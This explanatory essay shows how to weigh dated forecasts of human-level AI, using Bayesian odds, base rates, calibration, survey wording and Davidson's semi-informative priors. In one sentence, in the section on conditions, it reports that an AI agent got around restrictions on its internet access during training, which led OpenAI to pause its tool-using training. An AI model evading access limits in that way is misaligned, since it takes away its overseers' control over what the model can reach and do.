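# How to weigh a forecast that human-level AI will arrive by a given date

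## What a dated forecast is evidence for

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches capable people at most intellectual work. Researchers, company heads, investors and professional forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, and their dates differ by decades. A dated forecast is any claim that AI will reach a stated goal by a stated time, with or without a probability. Governments, firms and individuals plan around such dates, so it matters how much a given forecast should change anyone's mind.

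Three forecasts from 2026 show how widely predicted dates vary. The last of nine entries in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a large panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

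These goals differ, which accounts for some of the gap. It probably doesn't account for all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. (Language models drafted most of that review; the researchers directed and checked it.)

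### Reasons and testimony

A forecast should come with reasons, such as measurements, a trend, a calculation, or an argument that some obstacle will be overcome. Anyone with the time can check these reasons, regardless of who gave them. A reader can also rely on the fact that a particular person made the forecast, which philosophers call testimony. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without seeing the scan relies on testimony, which is sensible because doctors see many cases and usually learn how they turned out.

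Most forecasts mix the two. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The median is the date by which he thinks arrival is 50% likely, and the milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had added three new models and switched to a newer version of METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, in skilled-human time. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He had also cut the length of task that an automated coder must complete 80% of the time from three years of human work to one.

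Readers can calculate the effect of that last change: dividing the target by three saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at a steady four months per doubling, which is roughly a third of the whole revision. But Kokotajlo's reason for the cut was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. Anyone who hasn't worked with the model as he has must take that impression on trust, so even this unusually open forecast rests partly on his testimony.

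The prediction "AGI 2027" is almost entirely testimony. Benaich (2026), the investor behind the report, discusses three of its nine predictions in the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, but not this one. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone could grade the prediction, Lee (2026) found only one line of support on the report's website, to the effect that AI is moving so fast that AGI should come in 2027. Fast progress is some reason for the forecast, but the line doesn't explain why it points to that year in particular.

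OpenAI's case is harder to classify because the company published figures. Its agents' success rate on researchers' tasks rose between January and July 2026, though over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range still needed at least one human intervention. These figures have to count as testimony rather than reasons because nobody outside the company can check them. The tasks were OpenAI's own, an AI classifier that OpenAI ran judged the successes, and no outsider can repeat the count from the company's internal records.

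The distinction also helps readers avoid counting the same evidence twice. Once a reader has checked someone's reasons, that person's endorsement adds only what they know beyond those reasons. If five well-known people move their forecasts earlier after looking at the same METR chart, their revisions reflect one piece of evidence.

### How far evidence should move a probability

The arithmetic begins with a prior, which is the probability a reader gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. The prior is easier to work with as odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

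The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, joins the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If a claim has a starting probability of 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. (The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability, so the result isn't 30%.) Counting cases gives the same result. In 100 situations like the present one, the claim would be true in 10 and false in 90. If the evidence appears in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, it appears in 6 true cases and 18 false ones. The claim is therefore true in 6 of the 24 cases with the evidence,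 or 25%.

The same calculation applies to testimony, which supports a date to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to name it if it were right than if it were wrong. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, and later that year 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

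How much a forecast should change your estimate depends mostly on how likely the speaker was to make it even if it were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory head has a 90% chance of naming a near date if the date is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 10% to about 14%. If the chance of naming the date when it is wrong were only 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 50%.

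People who run AI laboratories see systems that nobody outside has seen. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, grants that AI builders have part of the picture, but he compares relying on them for dates to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions. The comparison seems fair, and it supports giving their forecasts a modest likelihood ratio. A ratio of exactly 1, which would mean the forecasts carry no information, would be too low given how much access these people have.

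Evidence that a reader already expected should also change their forecast very little. If they were 95% sure of seeing a piece of evidence, seeing it can raise a 10% probability to 10.5% at most. When METR published a report from inside Anthropic, many people revised their dates, and the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, asked what they had expected such a report to contain. Readers who distrusted the companies' own figures had more reason to revise their dates, because outside confirmation was new information to them.

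### Evidence owed

The same arithmetic runs backwards. Given a starting probability and the probability that somebody claims, it yields the strength of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Call this the evidence owed:

evidence owed = odds claimed ÷ starting odds

A forecaster who starts at 10% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3 to reach 25%, 9 to reach 50%, and 81 to reach 90%. Starting from 2%, reaching even 50% takes a ratio of 49. "AGI 2027" includes no probability, so nobody can tell whether it means "more likely than not" or "almost certainly". If those phrases mean 50% and 90%, the second requires a likelihood ratio nine times as large for a reader who starts at 10%.

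In 2021, Karnofsky cited an estimate that gave a 13% chance of transformative AI (his term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) by 2060. It used only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. After weighing everything, Karnofsky put the chance at about 50%. Moving from 13% to 50% requires evidence that is about 6.7 times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2060 as if it won't. A reader can ask whether the expert survey and the calculation of training costs that he relied on are together that strong.

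Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, so two independent sources with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a probability of 10% to 50%. If the second source only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't rise any further. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power strengthens the signal, because the methods are independent. The methods look less independent than that, because the people who answer surveys and trade on markets see the same model releases, and many of them have read the same projections of computing power.

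### Base rates and yearly chances

A starting probability usually comes from a reference class, the group of past cases from which one takes a base rate. Choosing the group is the difficult part, because a forecast like "AGI 2027" fits several. Benaich's team has graded 69 of its own report's predictions since 2018 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The strict hit rate was 48% overall and 20% for last year's ten predictions. Among predictions that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past, forecasters generally accept none as a hit.

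The 69 graded predictions mostly concern deals, laws, products and research results within a year, so their 48% success rate is a poor guide to an event as large as the arrival of human-level AI. The record of past AGI forecasts is more relevant. None has come true so far, but that doesn't justify a starting probability of zero, because no forecast of a first-time event can come true before the event happens.

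A forecast with a late median can still include a substantial chance of arrival much sooner. The hazard rate is the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If that rate is a steady 3% a year from the start of 2027, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, and the cumulative chance passes 50% in the 23rd year, 2049. Somebody with this view would therefore report a median very close to the expert panel's 2050. The single most likely year would be 2027, because AI can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived in any earlier one.

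### Why nobody can score these forecasts yet

Forecasters can earn trust by showing that they are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Measuring calibration requires many resolved forecasts with stated probabilities. The State of AI Report has 69 graded predictions, which show how many came true but can't show calibration because they lack probabilities. Resolved forecasts are even scarcer for human-level AI, which can arrive only once and has not yet arrived in any form that forecasters agree on. Sarma and colleagues state that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

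Lapsed dates are a partial exception. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small website called the AI Forecast Ledger, lists Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. That score is fair for an unhedged claim. But only people who named early dates can have missed so far. A forecast of 2050 can't lapse until 2050, so a running tally of misses will make late forecasters look wise for decades, whether or not they are.

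A forecast with a probability attached is even harder to prove wrong. Suppose one model gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the evidence favours the second model by a factor of only about two (0.97 to 0.50), which does little to settle which model is better. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by a factor of nearly seventeen (50 to 3).

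A forecast whose date has not arrived can be assessed only indirectly. One way is to grade its predictions that come due earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for their own scenario and found that measured progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Estimating an arrival date from that figure requires assuming that the pace will hold, but they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, before any speed-up from AI's own contribution to research.

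Another substitute is the forecaster's record on other subjects, but accuracy there may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the previous 18 months of AI progress had been underestimated most by the general public and by superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI forecasting systems have shown a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes systems that match the best humans on ordinary questions, though in a test about a year earlier such systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

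Credentials are an even weaker substitute because, as Karnofsky points out, no job or qualification makes anyone an expert on when such AI will arrive. He doesn't think people should ignore the question until a mature field exists, because one could take decades to form and the AI might arrive first.

All of these substitutes depend on eventually having an outcome to check. A forecast that doesn't define what it predicts may never have one. Lee expects that when the year is up, some people will say AGI is already here and others will say it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong.

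## Making the claim precise enough to score

Readers can score a forecast only after someone has written down the goal, the test for whether it has been reached, the date, the probability, and the conditions under which the forecast applies. Forecasters usually leave some of these out. Readers should fill the gaps before weighing any evidence, because they may otherwise be tempted to pick a definition that suits a conclusion they already hold.

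Some statements sound like forecasts but contain almost none of the five. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. That percentage isn't a probability, and no future event could contradict it. But he also said that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That is the part worth keeping, because events could contradict it.

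### Finding the claim

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement is falsifiable if people who accept it should expect to see different things from people who reject it. They divide AI predictions into four types, and the examples below are theirs. (A machine passes the Turing test if judges who exchange written messages with it can't reliably tell it from a person.)

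| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline: a goal by a date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | 2000 ends without a pass |
| Scenario: if some condition holds, an outcome follows | If someone builds human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment | Such AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
| Plan: a particular method will work | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI | Someone carries out the plan and gets no AI |
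| Statement about the field | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge | Someone builds AI without one |

Only the timeline includes a date, but people often treat the other types of claim as if they did too. An engineer who says that more computing power will produce human-level AI has described a plan, which could be correct even if it takes forty years. A critic who says that AI needs a new idea has made a statement about the field. That statement implies a late date only if new ideas take a long time to arrive, which is a separate claim.

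Philosophical arguments are harder to turn into claims that can be scored. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove about itself. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this puts no limit on what a machine can do, so it's unclear how anyone would test it. They turn the intuition behind it into the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Another argument they discuss against human-level AI starts from a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof rules out almost nothing, because a machine could still beat people in every situation a person will ever meet.

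Restating a claim precisely enough to score usually makes it weaker and more likely to be true. The speaker may also disown the new version. Armstrong and colleagues accept that risk, but they insist on looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version, since it is easy to exaggerate an opponent's claim or weaken one's own.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and described near-total automation in two ways. They asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, in a separate question, when the same would be true of every occupation. In both questions, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in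 itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The two medians should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They note that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the tasks question. The occupations question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may instead have read "occupation" as including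 physical work, or as requiring that employers adopt the machines.

Sarma and colleagues make that last misreading in their review for RAND. They describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's wording contradicts this.

The gap between the median dates for tasks and occupations was 104 years in the 2022 survey, with medians of 2060 and 2164. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the series, collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new medians are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is now 56 years, and AI Impacts still can't explain it.

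Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. On the tasks question, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

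AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the tasks and occupations questions and quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a median. This is a better summary than either median alone, although part of the 55-year spread comes from how the questions were worded rather than from what the surveyed researchers believe about AI. Someone who says "experts expect it by 2047" is quoting the median for only one of the two questions, and the median for the other falls in the next century.

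### From a definition to a test

The State of AI Report's list includes both an undefined "AGI 2027" and a forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. Anyone can settle the second forecast by reading the card companies' rules, but the result for "AGI 2027" depends on whose definition the grader picks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has already said that AGI exists, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

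The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined AGI for its panel in much more detail, as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. But a footnote on the same page defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting the panel's 2050 should say which definition they mean. The fuller definition is the safer choice because it appears in the description of the question itself.

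Someone still has to judge whether a system meets the definition, and experts can disagree. An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists. The respondents disagreed even though they had the same definition and could look at the same products.

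FRI deals with this by asking whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. That guarantees an answer, but it makes the question about what panelists will say. This distinction has already caused problems with another FRI question, on how fast AI will progress by 2030. FRI first reported the result as a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario. After criticism, it changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The two claims are different, because someone certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose the scenario would give almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

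A benchmark can settle a forecast without a vote, but people can still disagree about how to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

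The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, produced the lower score. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

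Suppose somebody had predicted that an AI would score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. They could declare the prediction met while a critic declared it still open, each citing a different score from ARC Prize. The higher score is a fair measure of what a model can do with the best software its maker can put around it, and the lower one is the better guide to how models compare. The predictor needed to specify in advance which score would count. A claim about AGI would also need an argument that a high score on these environments amounts to AGI, and ARC Prize itself doesn't make that argument.

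A loosely worded test also gives a forecaster more ways to be right. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard". It counted a hit when a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a leaderboard for web development, though it noted that this wasn't overall or sustained supremacy. The grade fits the prediction's wording, but a reader who remembers only the "hit" will overestimate what happened.

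### The most likely year and the even-odds year

A date without a probability can mean several things. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI overtakes human programmers and then human AI researchers during 2027. Many people took the title to mean that the authors thought AGI would probably arrive by then. The authors had said that the scenario used roughly their modal (single most likely) date, and that their medians were somewhat later.

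The modal year and the median differ because human-level AI can arrive only a few years early but many decades late. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the rest of the century. Her modal year is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029. She can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that it will end without human-level AI.

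### Conditions

FRI's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held all of the panel's median views would put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability would have to be 62.5%. The panel's conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this would happen in the late 2050s, about seven years later than the date given when the condition is left out.

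Other conditions are easier to miss. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead based their dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the assumption that AI would progress as fast as technically feasible. A few months later, two developers chose to go slower. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on hold until 28 August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

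A pause of a few weeks should delay a date by a few weeks at most, but an open-ended pause could delay it by longer. If 2028 passes without an automated coder, a forecaster can say that the assumption of no long pause failed, so the forecast was never tested. Sometimes that will be true. To avoid excusing every missed date this way, the forecaster has to say in advance how long a pause must last to void the forecast.

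It also helps to give a probability for each case. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that no long pause will happen, and gives human-level AI by some date a 50% chance without a long pause and a 20% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. The breakdown is useful to governments too. Sarma and colleagues complain that decision-makers can learn little from a single figure, such as 20%, about whether anything they do would change it, and they want forecasters to ask how dates would shift under different policies.

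### Rewriting a vague claim

NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, believes broadly superhuman AI could be 15 months away. NDTV explains this as AI that can match or outperform the world's best experts in almost every field. Lin also expects a considerable delay between AI being able to do most jobs and people losing them, partly because there aren't yet enough robots. A fair rewrite of his forecast should therefore test what AI can do in non-physical work and leave out employment figures.

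| Part | As reported | Scorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Matches or beats the world's best experts in almost every field | Matches or beats leading practitioners in at least 36 of 40 named non-physical occupations |
| Test | None | An independent body sets ten new assignments per occupation. Judges who don't know which work is whose must rate the AI's as at least as good on five or more. The AI uses one harness, fixed beforehand, and gets no human help |
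| Date | "just 15 months away" | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | "could be" | 30% |
| Conditions | None | Void if any of the three leading developers stops training its most capable models for more than three months in total |

The 30% is a placeholder, since "could" is compatible with anything from 5% to 95% and only Lin can say what he meant. The date is 15 months after a 2026 interview, rounded. Thirty-six out of 40 occupations is one reading of "almost every", and Lin might prefer 30 or 39.

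The bigger problem is that somebody would have to pay for 400 comparisons with leading practitioners, and nobody has promised to. The forecast therefore needs a fallback, such as a vote on 31 January 2028 by a panel whose members both sides agree on in advance. A vote would have some of the same problems as FRI's question, but it would at least produce an answer.

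## Setting the starting probability and the evidence owed

People who doubt early dates for human-level AI often appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. David Hume argued in 1748 that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in the early nineteenth century that the more extraordinary a fact is, the stronger the proof it needs.

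The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule if an extraordinary claim is one with a low starting probability and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%.

The evidence can be of any kind. When a newspaper prints a winning lottery number that had one chance in ten million of coming up, readers rightly believe it, because a newspaper that got the number wrong would be very unlikely to print that particular one. Several independent pieces of weaker evidence can also be enough.

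The hard part is deciding how low the starting probability should be, and the maxim doesn't help with that.

### Why a forecast can seem "too wild"

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky examined the common reaction that transformative AI this century is "too wild" to believe. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind some simple view that makes the claim look very unlikely. Each such view supplies a starting probability. Similarly, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from all the start-ups that weren't.

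Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, because AI could soon replace humans as the main force in world events and might go on to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. One way to set a starting probability for this claim is to count centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future lasts as long as the past, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

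Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and serious work on AI began less than a century ago. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years, each century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. Raising that to 15–30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, and Karnofsky accepts that he still has a burden of proof. But that burden comes from the claim about all of human history. The claim that AI will match people at intellectual work by a certain date is much weaker and needs less evidence.

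Another starting point is the history of economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, while AI that automated scientific research might push growth to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. He is less sceptical of later dates because growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and one projection of that acceleration reaches growth above 30% a year between 2043 and 2065.

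That projection is weak evidence. Its author advised reading it loosely, and Karnofsky notes a debate over whether the record shows steady acceleration or several very different eras. At most, it shows that two centuries of steady growth don't rule out a sudden change. The objection from growth also concerns AI's effect on the economy, so it is weaker against a forecast that says only that such AI will exist.

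Karnofsky also denies that past AI hype justifies a heavy burden of proof. He disclosed that most of the research behind his replies came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then co-led.

### What critics would accept as evidence

Critics of short timelines say that proponents haven't met the burden of proof. They object that scenarios like *AI 2027* persuade by telling a story, and that an equally coherent story could end differently. They distrust models whose authors chose the assumptions by intuition. They also point out that rapid progress on software tasks may be weak evidence of progress in other work. Some want decisions to be based on studies that have held up under outside scrutiny and replication.

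These objections are mostly claims about likelihood ratios. If a modeller could have adjusted the assumptions to produce almost any date, the model was almost equally likely to produce an early date whether or not that date is right, so its ratio is close to 1. Results on software tasks have a higher ratio for a forecast of automated coding than for a forecast about every intellectual occupation.

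These are good reasons to discount the evidence, but not to ignore it. A government deciding this year whether to prepare for human-level AI has to act on some probability, even if nobody has replicated the relevant studies. Karnofsky also argues against waiting until experts agree. If everyone ignored ideas that lacked an expert consensus, he says, it is hard to see how any true idea could move from the fringe to acceptance. Acting earlier will sometimes mean acting on false alarms, and he accepts some risk of self-delusion as a result.

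Critics who call early AGI an extraordinary claim also need to give its starting probability. "Extraordinary" could mean 5% or one in a million, and a one-in-a-million claim needs far more evidence.

### From sunrises to AGI

One way to get a number is to use almost no information about AI itself. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Every year this person learns how much research and computation people have put into AI, and whether AGI exists yet. They learn nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI arriving by a later date. He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. (The 13% chance of transformative AI by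 2060 that Karnofsky cited was really Davidson's figure for AGI.)

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day and that, before any observations, it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. These assumptions are equivalent to counting one success and one failure before the observations begin. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

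By 2020, researchers had spent 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the following year and 20% by the end of 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Those early probabilities are too high given how long ambitious research projects take, so the rule is a poor starting point.

Counting in months also changes the answer, raising the chance for the first ten years to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, warns that the rule performs especially badly when success is expected to take a long time and people have been watching only briefly.

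Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose p, the chance of success in the first year. If p is 1/300, she reasons as if she had seen one success in 300 attempts before research began. Each failed year adds one attempt, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(1/p + n).

For example, take the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 as failures, treating 2026 as already over. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1 in 370, and the chance of no AGI that year is 369/370. If 2027 fails too, the chance of failure in 2028 is 370/371, followed by 371/372 and 372/373 for the next two years. When these four fractions are multiplied, each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 369/373. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is the remaining 4/373, or 1.1%. The same cancellation works for any number of years:

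chance of success within m more years = m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The next table applies this to the end of 2030 for different values of p. The last column shows how much evidence someone would need to justify a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then.

| Chance in the first year (p) | Starting probability of AGI by the end of 2030 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.4% | 267 |
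| 1/300 | 1.1% | 92 |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 42 |
| 1/50 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 5.3% | 18 |

A ratio of 18 is enough only for someone who would have given AGI even odds of arriving in the first year of research. That view implied a 1 in 71 chance of going 70 years without AGI, whereas a first-year probability of 1/300 implied an 81% chance. Someone who initially gave the two views equal weight should now favour 1/300 by more than 57 to 1.

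Forecasts of later dates need evidence too. The median views of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. With p at 1/300, the starting probability for that date is 6%, so the panel needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson preferred values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He based this range on four reference classes, giving most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50% chance in the first 50 years, gives a p of 1/50.

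Another class was well-known mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson thought this class was the least relevant of the four. He also argued that technologies which transform work and society are rare enough to keep p below about 1/130.

He called all these arguments fairly weak and said that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. For a forecast of even odds by 2030, moving p from 1/100 to 1/1000 raises the evidence owed from 42 to 267. So two people who agree on all the evidence about AI could still disagree about whether it is enough to support the forecast.

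A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of his work, noted that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson used similar reasoning to limit p. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a high p for each would imply frequent successes. He expected fewer than one every twenty years, which suggested keeping p below 1/100, though he put little trust in the exact figure.

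Another commenter, responding to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report, called the method useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. We can answer this objection by restating p without mentioning a first trial. A p of 1/300 means even odds of success within the first 299 years of research, which people can understand even if they dispute the figure.

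A better objection is that the model makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that early success is very unlikely. He kept the total chance of success in the first century the same, which moved probability from the early years to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The absurd probabilities for the early years therefore make little difference to the later ones.

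### Choosing when to start counting

The number of past failures depends on the start date. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event became significantly more likely. Someone estimating the chance of a nuclear war, for instance, shouldn't count the years before two countries had nuclear weapons. For AGI, the natural choice is 1956. Davidson also tried 2000, about when computing power comparable to the human brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

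With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.8% starting from 2000, 4.2% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1650. With p at 1/50, the same start dates gave 19%, 12% and 3.7%. The start date matters less when p is small because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, reduces the chance to 0.2%. But this treats a year of ancient farming as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the chance rose back to 3.1% for a p of 1/300.

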